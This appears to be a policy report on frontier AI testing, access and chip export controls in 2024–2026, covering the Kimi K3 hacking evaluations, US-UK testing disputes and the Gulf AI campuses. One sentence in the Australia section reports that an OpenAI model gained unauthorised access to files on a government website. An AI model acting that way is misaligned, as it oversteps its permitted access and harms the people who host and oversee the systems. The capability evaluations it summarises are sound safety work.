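Britain cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its institute relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories, even though the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

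American testing before release is also formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), developers who take part give the government models above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a foreign institute cannot tell whether it could qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as part of a shift that takes decisions about access out of open politics.

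Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

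These powers apply to models on the European market, so they are much less useful against a developer that offers a model only to American organisations. They also do not give the Commission a general right to test every model before release, and a developer could respond to a demand by keeping its model out of Europe. British testers, who rely entirely on developers' goodwill, have sometimes seen a model earlier than a regulator could have demanded it.

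### The British-American assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

One test used ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't reach, and the last step is to run code of the attacker's choosing. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, scored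 24%.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker had to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
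| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the target.

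CAISI also combines results from different tests into one score for each model. A 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model scoring 400 points lower would solve about one in eleven. Kimi K3's score, based on ExploitBench alone, is the least certain.

### What a third country could conclude

An outside government can learn more from a success than from a failure. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten attempts, so it can break into a small, weakly defended network once someone gives it a way in. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such attacks are no longer confined to a few closed models. Kimi K3's success rate is much less clear. If the ten attempts were independent, one success is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 44%. Likewise, a model that could run its own code in 7% of tasks like those in ExploitBench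 would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

The ranking is more secure, because both tests put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the strongest closed models, but it may not last long. In a separate study that July, the British institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A country planning its defences around Kimi K3's position in July should expect better open-weight models soon.

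An outside government could repeat the part of the work that measures how good Kimi K3 is. Moonshot later published the model's weights under a licence that lets others run it on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and ExploitBench is public. Britain's AI Security Institute had announced that it planned to test the model again with its own tasks once it had the weights. But an outside government could not repeat the comparison with the American models, because only their developers can switch off the safeguards, so it would have to take on trust how far Kimi K3 lags behind them.

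The assessment does not help with several other decisions. For example, a health ministry deciding whether to use Kimi K3 would also need to know whether its answers are reliable, whether they are politically slanted, and whether someone has hidden a weakness in the model. The institutes did not test for any of these.

### The request to test in the United States first

Trouble over British access began with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026 for a group of American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that the British institute was unable to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The restriction to American customers doesn't fully explain this, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic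 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

On 24 September the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. He or she defended the request "because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

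The White House had therefore asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But a delay that lasts until release has the same effect as a ban on testing before release, and later reports described the request that way. Anthropic and OpenAI were not required to comply, but they had good reason to, since the government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models through export controls that June.

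According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and said it was working with the government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the request. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the report, so this request may not have been the reason. OpenAI had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September. It is unclear whether either company held back the models it launched on 22 September.

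The British government played the matter down, saying that its institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already written to a parliamentary committee, stressing that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented big advances across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The September request showed that a good relationship with a company is not enough to secure access if the company's government objects.

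The administration changed its mind within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, confirmed it in a speech the next day. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that Britain could test the latest generation of models, but in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* he attributes this to conversations and mentions no signed agreement.

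On 1 December the British institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI was evidently still giving the institute deep access, although the tests do not show whether it had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Both models took control of a simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed attempt. The network's designers had hardened it and had not planted a route for the attacker.

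Access to a model for testing also doesn't guarantee access for use. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic had just switched off both models for all users, including those in Britain.

### When to accept a foreign result

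A government should first ask whether the testers are competent and whether they had access to the model it intends to use. Safeguards, tools and updates can all make the product on sale behave differently from the version tested. The government can learn little from a test of the bare model about how well the finished product resists misuse, or from a good result for the finished product about what a thief could do with the weights.

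The British institute's account of Zero Energy shows how disclosure helps outsiders judge an institute's findings. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: there were no human defenders, an important Windows protection was switched off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". The router made this network easier to attack, but better tools or a larger budget could still improve the models' performance. Without the caveats, a foreign government might have concluded that no network was safe, which British officials specifically warned against.

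Independence is harder to judge from outside. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill have a reason to go easy on it, and those who answer to a minister may find it awkward to contradict government policy. No public evidence shows that the British institute has softened a result, but softening would be hard to detect. Even British legislators have had trouble questioning its staff. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A foreign parliament would have less standing to insist on a meeting.

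The government also needs a way to repeat some of its partner's tests, though not all of them. Suppose it repeats one test in five, chosen at random, and a repeat always exposes a distorted result. If the partner has distorted ten results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the partner has distorted only one, the chance is 20%. Spot checks therefore discourage repeated distortion much better than a single lie about an important model.

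Aviation shows what can happen when regulators defer too much. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed checking to Boeing, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted the FAA's decision. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In March 2019 China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The European regulator still employed engineers who understood flight controls, so it could carry out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021. A government that only reads other people's AI test results will gradually lose the staff who could check them independently, and it may not notice until it doubts a result or stops receiving results.

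### Sharing the work

Testing everything at home would be wasteful, and for most countries impossible. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. After that, the typical successful attempt cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the effort goes into building a good test, so a second country could learn a lot by borrowing one. Developers also have good reason to limit early access to a few institutes, because each additional group of testers makes a leak more likely.

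Borrowed tests can repeat the original designers' mistakes, though. If one model in ten has a dangerous capability and a test detects it 80% of the time, 2% of all models are dangerous and pass. A second test that uses different methods and detects 80% of those would reduce the figure to 0.4%. A second institute that reuses the first one's tasks would probably miss the same models. It could expose a false report or a faulty setup, but not a danger that the designers had overlooked. Sharing tasks widely also makes them more likely to end up in developers' training data, which would make high scores less meaningful.

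Under a 1981 arrangement, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. AI institutes could divide the work in the same way, but they do not yet have agreed methods for most dangers, and an AI model can change far more quickly than a chemical.

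Australia has to decide how to divide the work between foreign institutes and a new one of its own. In November 2025 its government announced an AI Safety Institute that would start in 2026 with about A$30 million. Two events since then have shown its dependence on other countries. Australian security agencies were among the foreign users that temporarily lost access to Mythos. Then in September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a machine-assisted summary of newspaper reporting, describes a Democratic congresswoman's call for close intelligence allies to get priority access to AI. Her support is welcome to Australia, but the US administration decides who gets access.

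An institute of that size can't match the British one, but it can run open-weight models on its own machines and test how well Australian government systems withstand them, which a foreign institute is unlikely to do. For closed models, it will depend on the developers' consent or on results from London and Washington. Hiring a few people who can rerun those tests would be a better first investment than building a second version of Zero Energy.

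## Placing American AI chips abroad: country tiers and the Gulf campuses, 2024–2026

The United States also has to decide which countries to trust with its companies' chips and models. In January 2025 the Biden administration set global rules on where advanced chips and model weights could go. The Trump administration dropped them four months later and made deals with individual countries instead, including a very large one with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

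### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, sorted countries into three groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts eighteen allies in the favoured group and about 120 countries in the middle one.

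| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit for companies based in the group |
| Middle group | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | National limits, with more for approved companies |
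| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others | Licences normally refused |

The framework measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Its government could double this limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the limit, so it would hardly have affected most universities and hospitals.

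Large data centres needed a different route. A company from the middle group could apply for approval to import up to about 320,000 H100s over two years. A company from the United States or a favoured partner could get approval to build in many countries at once, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. The 7% limit was a serious obstacle to data centres of the size the UAE wanted, because an American company filling a one-gigawatt data centre there would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of similar data centres worldwide.

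Approved companies had to meet the American government's strictest cybersecurity standard for ordinary cloud services, guard their buildings, vet their staff and report where the chips were. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the framework and a year for three paragraphs of the data-centre requirements.

The framework also introduced the first American control on model weights. It exempted open-weight models and covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold hardly any model had reached at the time. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach it. A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, which the bureau would normally refuse. Companies based in the favoured countries were exempt if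 they kept the weights there. Customers elsewhere could still use a closed model over the internet.

### Objections from the middle group

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. On the day the framework came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the unequal treatment and argued that the whole union should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland was especially unhappy because it hosts American troops and buys many American weapons. The division also fitted badly with the European single market, in which a German company can normally move its equipment to Poland without permission.

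Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that the limits would push countries such as Switzerland, Poland and the UAE towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had an interest in this argument because it wanted to sell to those countries. Huawei could not have filled much of the gap, because it makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The warning was more plausible for the longer term, because a country that expects to hit a limit in 2027 has reason to start looking for other suppliers in 2025.

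The framework never made clear why Spain was among the favoured partners while Poland was in the middle group. Defenders of the tiers could argue that a country with reliable soldiers may still have customs officers who miss a falsely labelled server, but that applies equally to the favoured partners. A public test of customs enforcement, data-centre security and company ownership would have given the countries in the middle group something to work towards.

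On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's client note, says the bureau told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to take effect two days later. The same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that American industry, partners and allies had all protested, and that companies were long unsure which parts of the framework still applied because the bureau did not formally remove it until November 2026.

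### The rules since November 2026

In the meantime, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy towards China itself. The bureau now reviews licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The United States was asking Gulf states to keep American chips from China while considering whether to allow direct sales of some of those chips to China. The newest chips, which the Gulf states wanted most, remained under tighter control.

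The current rules date from 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, with the exemption for American companies described earlier. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the same assumptions as before, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the limit allows ordinary business use but very little frontier model training.

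A data centre can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across connected sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the exporter must also be able to show how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce also threatens to punish countries that tolerate evasion, such as by restricting imports or moving them to a worse position in its country groups.

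The rule's legal basis is less secure than these threats suggest. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to tell companies its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. In its announcement, the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A host state that bases its policy on this rule has to allow for a successful court challenge.

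The November rule removed the control on model weights along with the rest of the framework. The United States can still restrict models by other means, as it did in June 2026, but it no longer has a general licence requirement based on training compute.

### Microsoft, G42 and the assurance agreement

The main Emirati company in these deals is G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An American company that relies on G42's assurances is therefore also relying on the Emirati state.

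G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company said it was removing Chinese hardware from its systems and had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Brad Smith joined G42's board.

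Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which negotiated it in consultation with both governments. It sets out obligations on the security of the technology, the vetting of customers and responsible use. The companies have not published the full text. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. The prospect of damages may deter a company that wants to do business worldwide, but damages would not recover stolen model weights.

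Removing the Chinese equipment was a costly gesture of the kind Andrew Kydd studied. G42 had to pay for replacements and gave up Chinese partners who might have been useful later. But it stood to gain access to the world's best chips, and a company that planned to share them with China would value that access at least as much as one that did not. The removal therefore shows that G42 badly wanted American technology, but it is weaker evidence of what G42 would do with it. The clearer benefit was practical, since Huawei can't interfere with a network through equipment that is gone.

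Microsoft later disclosed that under Biden it had received licences to bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE for its own data centres. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it another 60,400. These approvals went to an American operator with its own security staff, so they required much less trust in G42 than a direct sale.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

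On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and said G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on technology supply chains.

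The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster. G42 is building it through its data-centre company, Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Emirati companies would control the land, buildings and power supply, while American companies would run the machines and decide who could use them. If the two sides fell out, the UAE could shut down the data centre more easily than it could use the chips itself, because its engineers would need the operators' passwords, software and updates.

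Reuters reported in May 2025 that the American and Emirati governments were discussing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved far fewer for G42, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), the approval depended on security assurances and a controlled operating environment that both governments would oversee. On 8 May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had been delivered. Approving a limited number first resembles the small early steps in Kydd's model, although the American government has not published the results of its checks.

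Two months later the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE out of two country groups for states that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and into group A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes A:5 as the group with the best access to licence exceptions, but corrects press reports that chips no longer needed licences at all. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the rule names particular parties in the UAE that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence. The November rule keeps this arrangement, so everyone else in the UAE still has to apply for a licence.

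Washington thus chooses which organisations within the UAE to trust, rather than trusting or distrusting the country as a whole. The bureau justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its commitments against diversion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Critics suspected another motive. The rule promised favourable review for applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reposted CNBC article, reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called on the commerce secretary to testify about it. The payment makes the upgrade weaker evidence that American officials had independently judged the UAE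 to be safe, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded chips for money.

In August 2026 Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment inside. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The two buildings make up 4% of the planned five gigawatts.

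### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia announced its own AI company, HUMAIN, a few days before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced. Its main backer is the country's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 HUMAIN received the same approval as G42, for chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that HUMAIN plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity, says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors.

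The July 2026 rule covered only the UAE, so Saudi Arabia had the same initial allowance as the UAE but not its better legal status. The UAE had a head start because Microsoft had been running licensed chips there for some time and G42 had already negotiated security commitments. That record probably helped, but the public documents don't show how much it mattered compared with defence ties or investment.

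### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf projects first point to Emirati investment in the United States. Al Otaiba says that the UAE has invested a trillion dollars there and committed another $1.4 trillion over ten years. The second figure is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The country's sovereign funds are very large, so a good part of this may materialise, but a pledge of that size should not be treated as guaranteed.

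The energy argument is stronger. The UAE has gas, nuclear and solar power, and a government powerful enough to approve a site quickly. Jasmin said he had never seen so large a project move so fast in almost thirty years in the industry, although he was describing his own company's work. Even the UAE will have to build a lot more generating capacity. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

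Supporters also expect the projects to tie the Gulf to American technology. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), Al Otaiba says of his country's choice, "We are not hedging," and adds that the campus could serve about half the world's population. The need to replace the chips is a stronger reason to expect such ties than speeches like his. Unlike the mines that Raymond Vernon studied, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a host that seized them would have ageing machines and no supplier for the next generation.

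### Documented breaches and feared ones

Critics worry most that chips will be diverted to China. There is good evidence that this happens, though the best of it comes from South-East Asia. The trade records that Juniewicz compared are consistent with $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia. The November 2026 rule also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, and an alleged Chinese spy linked to it. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as the scandal grew, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to it. The claims about Megaspeed are still allegations, and none of this shows that anyone has diverted chips from the Abu Dhabi campus. But the campus received its first chips only in May 2026, so its clean record so far offers little reassurance about diversion.

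David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that smuggling from such a site would be easy to detect because inspectors can count the racks, which weigh well over a tonne each. He was right about theft of the hardware, and location checks built into chips could make counting even easier. But counting racks doesn't show who is using them. In a data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a Chinese customer behind a front company would exceed the new 12-million-TPP limit by renting less than 1% of the capacity. American operators are better placed to notice this than a visiting inspector because they can see customers' accounts and how heavily they use the machines.

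Model weights might be stolen from the Gulf campuses. The first Stargate UAE buildings were still being fitted out in August 2026, so there was no operating record to examine, but the concern is reasonable because the host's security services would be among the most likely thieves. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping its newest models elsewhere and using the Gulf site for models it has already released to customers, because the theft of those models would do less damage.

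Whether hosting data centres gives the UAE leverage over the United States is also unproven. In May 2025 critics said that the UAE might threaten to switch off American AI services to win a diplomatic argument. The threat would be hard to carry out if the UAE hosted only 200 megawatts, because American companies could move the work elsewhere, but it would be more serious at five gigawatts. The UAE's investments in American AI companies also give it influence, which it would keep even if the data centres moved.

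Repression at home is the best documented of the concerns, although the evidence predates the campus and involves American hacking expertise rather than AI chips. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military employees agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking services they had provided to an Emirati company without an export licence. A Reuters investigation had found in 2019 that the Emirati programme spied on human-rights activists, among others. One of those activists, Ahmed Mansoor, has been in prison since 2017.

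Safeguards against China would not prevent a repetition. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Some of those agencies watch dissidents. An American operator could refuse to serve them, but their government controls the operator's landlord.

### The strikes of March 2026

In March 2026 Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon said that drones had struck both Emirati sites directly, causing structural damage and disrupting their power supply. Six months later its cloud services in the region were still not back to normal. American policy had concentrated on what a host state might do, or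 let others do, with American technology, rather than on attacks by another country.

The UAE had not betrayed Amazon. Its closeness to the United States, its supplier, had helped to make it a target in a war that the United States had joined but the UAE had stayed out of. Even an entirely loyal state may be unable to protect what it hosts, and in this case more loyalty might have meant more danger. Khazna says that all of its own data centres kept running throughout. Iran may have chosen American sites deliberately, or Khazna may have been lucky, but there were too few strikes to tell.

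In April the Iranian armed forces identified Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. Being near the base made the site a poor location for a data centre, although it made sense for a military alliance.

The Straits Times reports that by September Emirati officials were revising the plan for the campus. Four people familiar with the discussions said it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre complex. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive military data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and it kept the details under review. The two accounts may be compatible, because the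 first phase was to continue at the original site with extra protection.

Splitting a campus into several sites makes it less likely that attacks will destroy all the chips, but it can make the model weights easier to steal. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed in a year, independently of the others. A single campus then has a 10% chance of losing everything. Five equal sites would lose the same amount on average, but the chance of losing all of them would be one in 100,000. If each site instead had a 10% chance of being broken into by a thief, and all five held a copy of the same model, the thief could steal the weights from any of them. The chance of theft would rise from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An operator could avoid much of this added risk by keeping its most valuable models at one or two sites, but those sites would then be more important to defend.

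### Anthropic's search for a second training base

Anthropic has been looking for a place outside the United States to train its models, which would put unreleased weights abroad. In the spring of 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum with the Australian government in Canberra. The company promised to share AI research and safety information with Australian regulators and called Australia a "natural partner", partly because the country invests in AI safety, according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says 'exploring' Australia data centre investments*. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* reports that the company was also hiring for that team, with jobs in London and Sydney.

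In July the Australian Financial Review reported that Anthropic wanted about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Australia by mid-2027 because it could not get enough at home. Australia's data centres had about 1.5 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Anthropic готова потратить миллиарды долларов на ЦОД в Австралии*, a Russian summary of the story, adds that the company hoped for a copyright exception that would let it train on Australian material, and that it offered to pay into a fund for authors. The Australian government had repeatedly said it did not want to weaken copyright for AI companies.

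Anthropic signed its first Australian lease in September, for a site about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, gives the site's size as 2.16 gigawatts, while Reuters reports a computing load of 1.44 gigawatts. The larger number probably includes cooling and other equipment. In November, Head Topics still described Australia as one of a handful of countries where Anthropic was considering training its models. Anthropic also leased capacity in Nova Scotia in October, its first in Canada, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*.

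Jeff Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy and a former American ambassador to Australia, told a conference in Sydney that the company wants regional sites, far from large cities and powered by renewable energy, according to newmoney's *Anthropic*, a Greek report on his remarks. Distance matters less for training models than for answering customers' questions, because nobody is waiting for a reply during training. Across its statements and requests, Anthropic puts a lot of weight on electricity, speed and copyright. The UAE can offer at least the first two. Australia adds a long intelligence alliance with the United States, independent courts and a location far from Iran. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation that works on AI security, argues that the United States should spread its risks by building in trusted countries, and that Australia should want to be one of them.

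Independent institutions can also slow a host country down. Australian planning rules let residents make non-binding submissions on the site near Brisbane. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* reports that 595 of nearly 600 submissions opposed the project or asked for a delay, mostly over water, electricity, noise, roads and housing. All but five of those objections came after the developer named Anthropic as the tenant. The UAE can promise a company a site much faster, largely because fewer people there can object.

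## Losing access to American technology: the 2025 warnings and the June 2026 shutoff

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during the war. Two months later the press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account. Both events led European governments to ask what else an American administration could switch off, though neither involved AI. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and users everywhere, including Americans, lost access to them.

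### Two warnings in 2025

The intelligence pause followed a public row between Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at the White House on 28 February 2025. Trump suspended weapons deliveries on 3 March, and two days later the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that intelligence sharing had stopped too. Ukraine used American information to find targets and get early warning of missile attacks. The satellite company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from images the US government had paid for. Washington lifted the pause on 11 March, after Ukrainian negotiators in Saudi Arabia accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire.

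The United States plainly coerced Ukraine by withholding something it needed until it moved toward negotiating. The military effect is harder to establish, because Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region that month but had already been advancing there. France kept sharing its own intelligence, though no European country could replace everything the Americans had supplied.

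The International Criminal Court in The Hague lost much less, and accounts differ on how. In February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and his administration applied them to the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally may not serve a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

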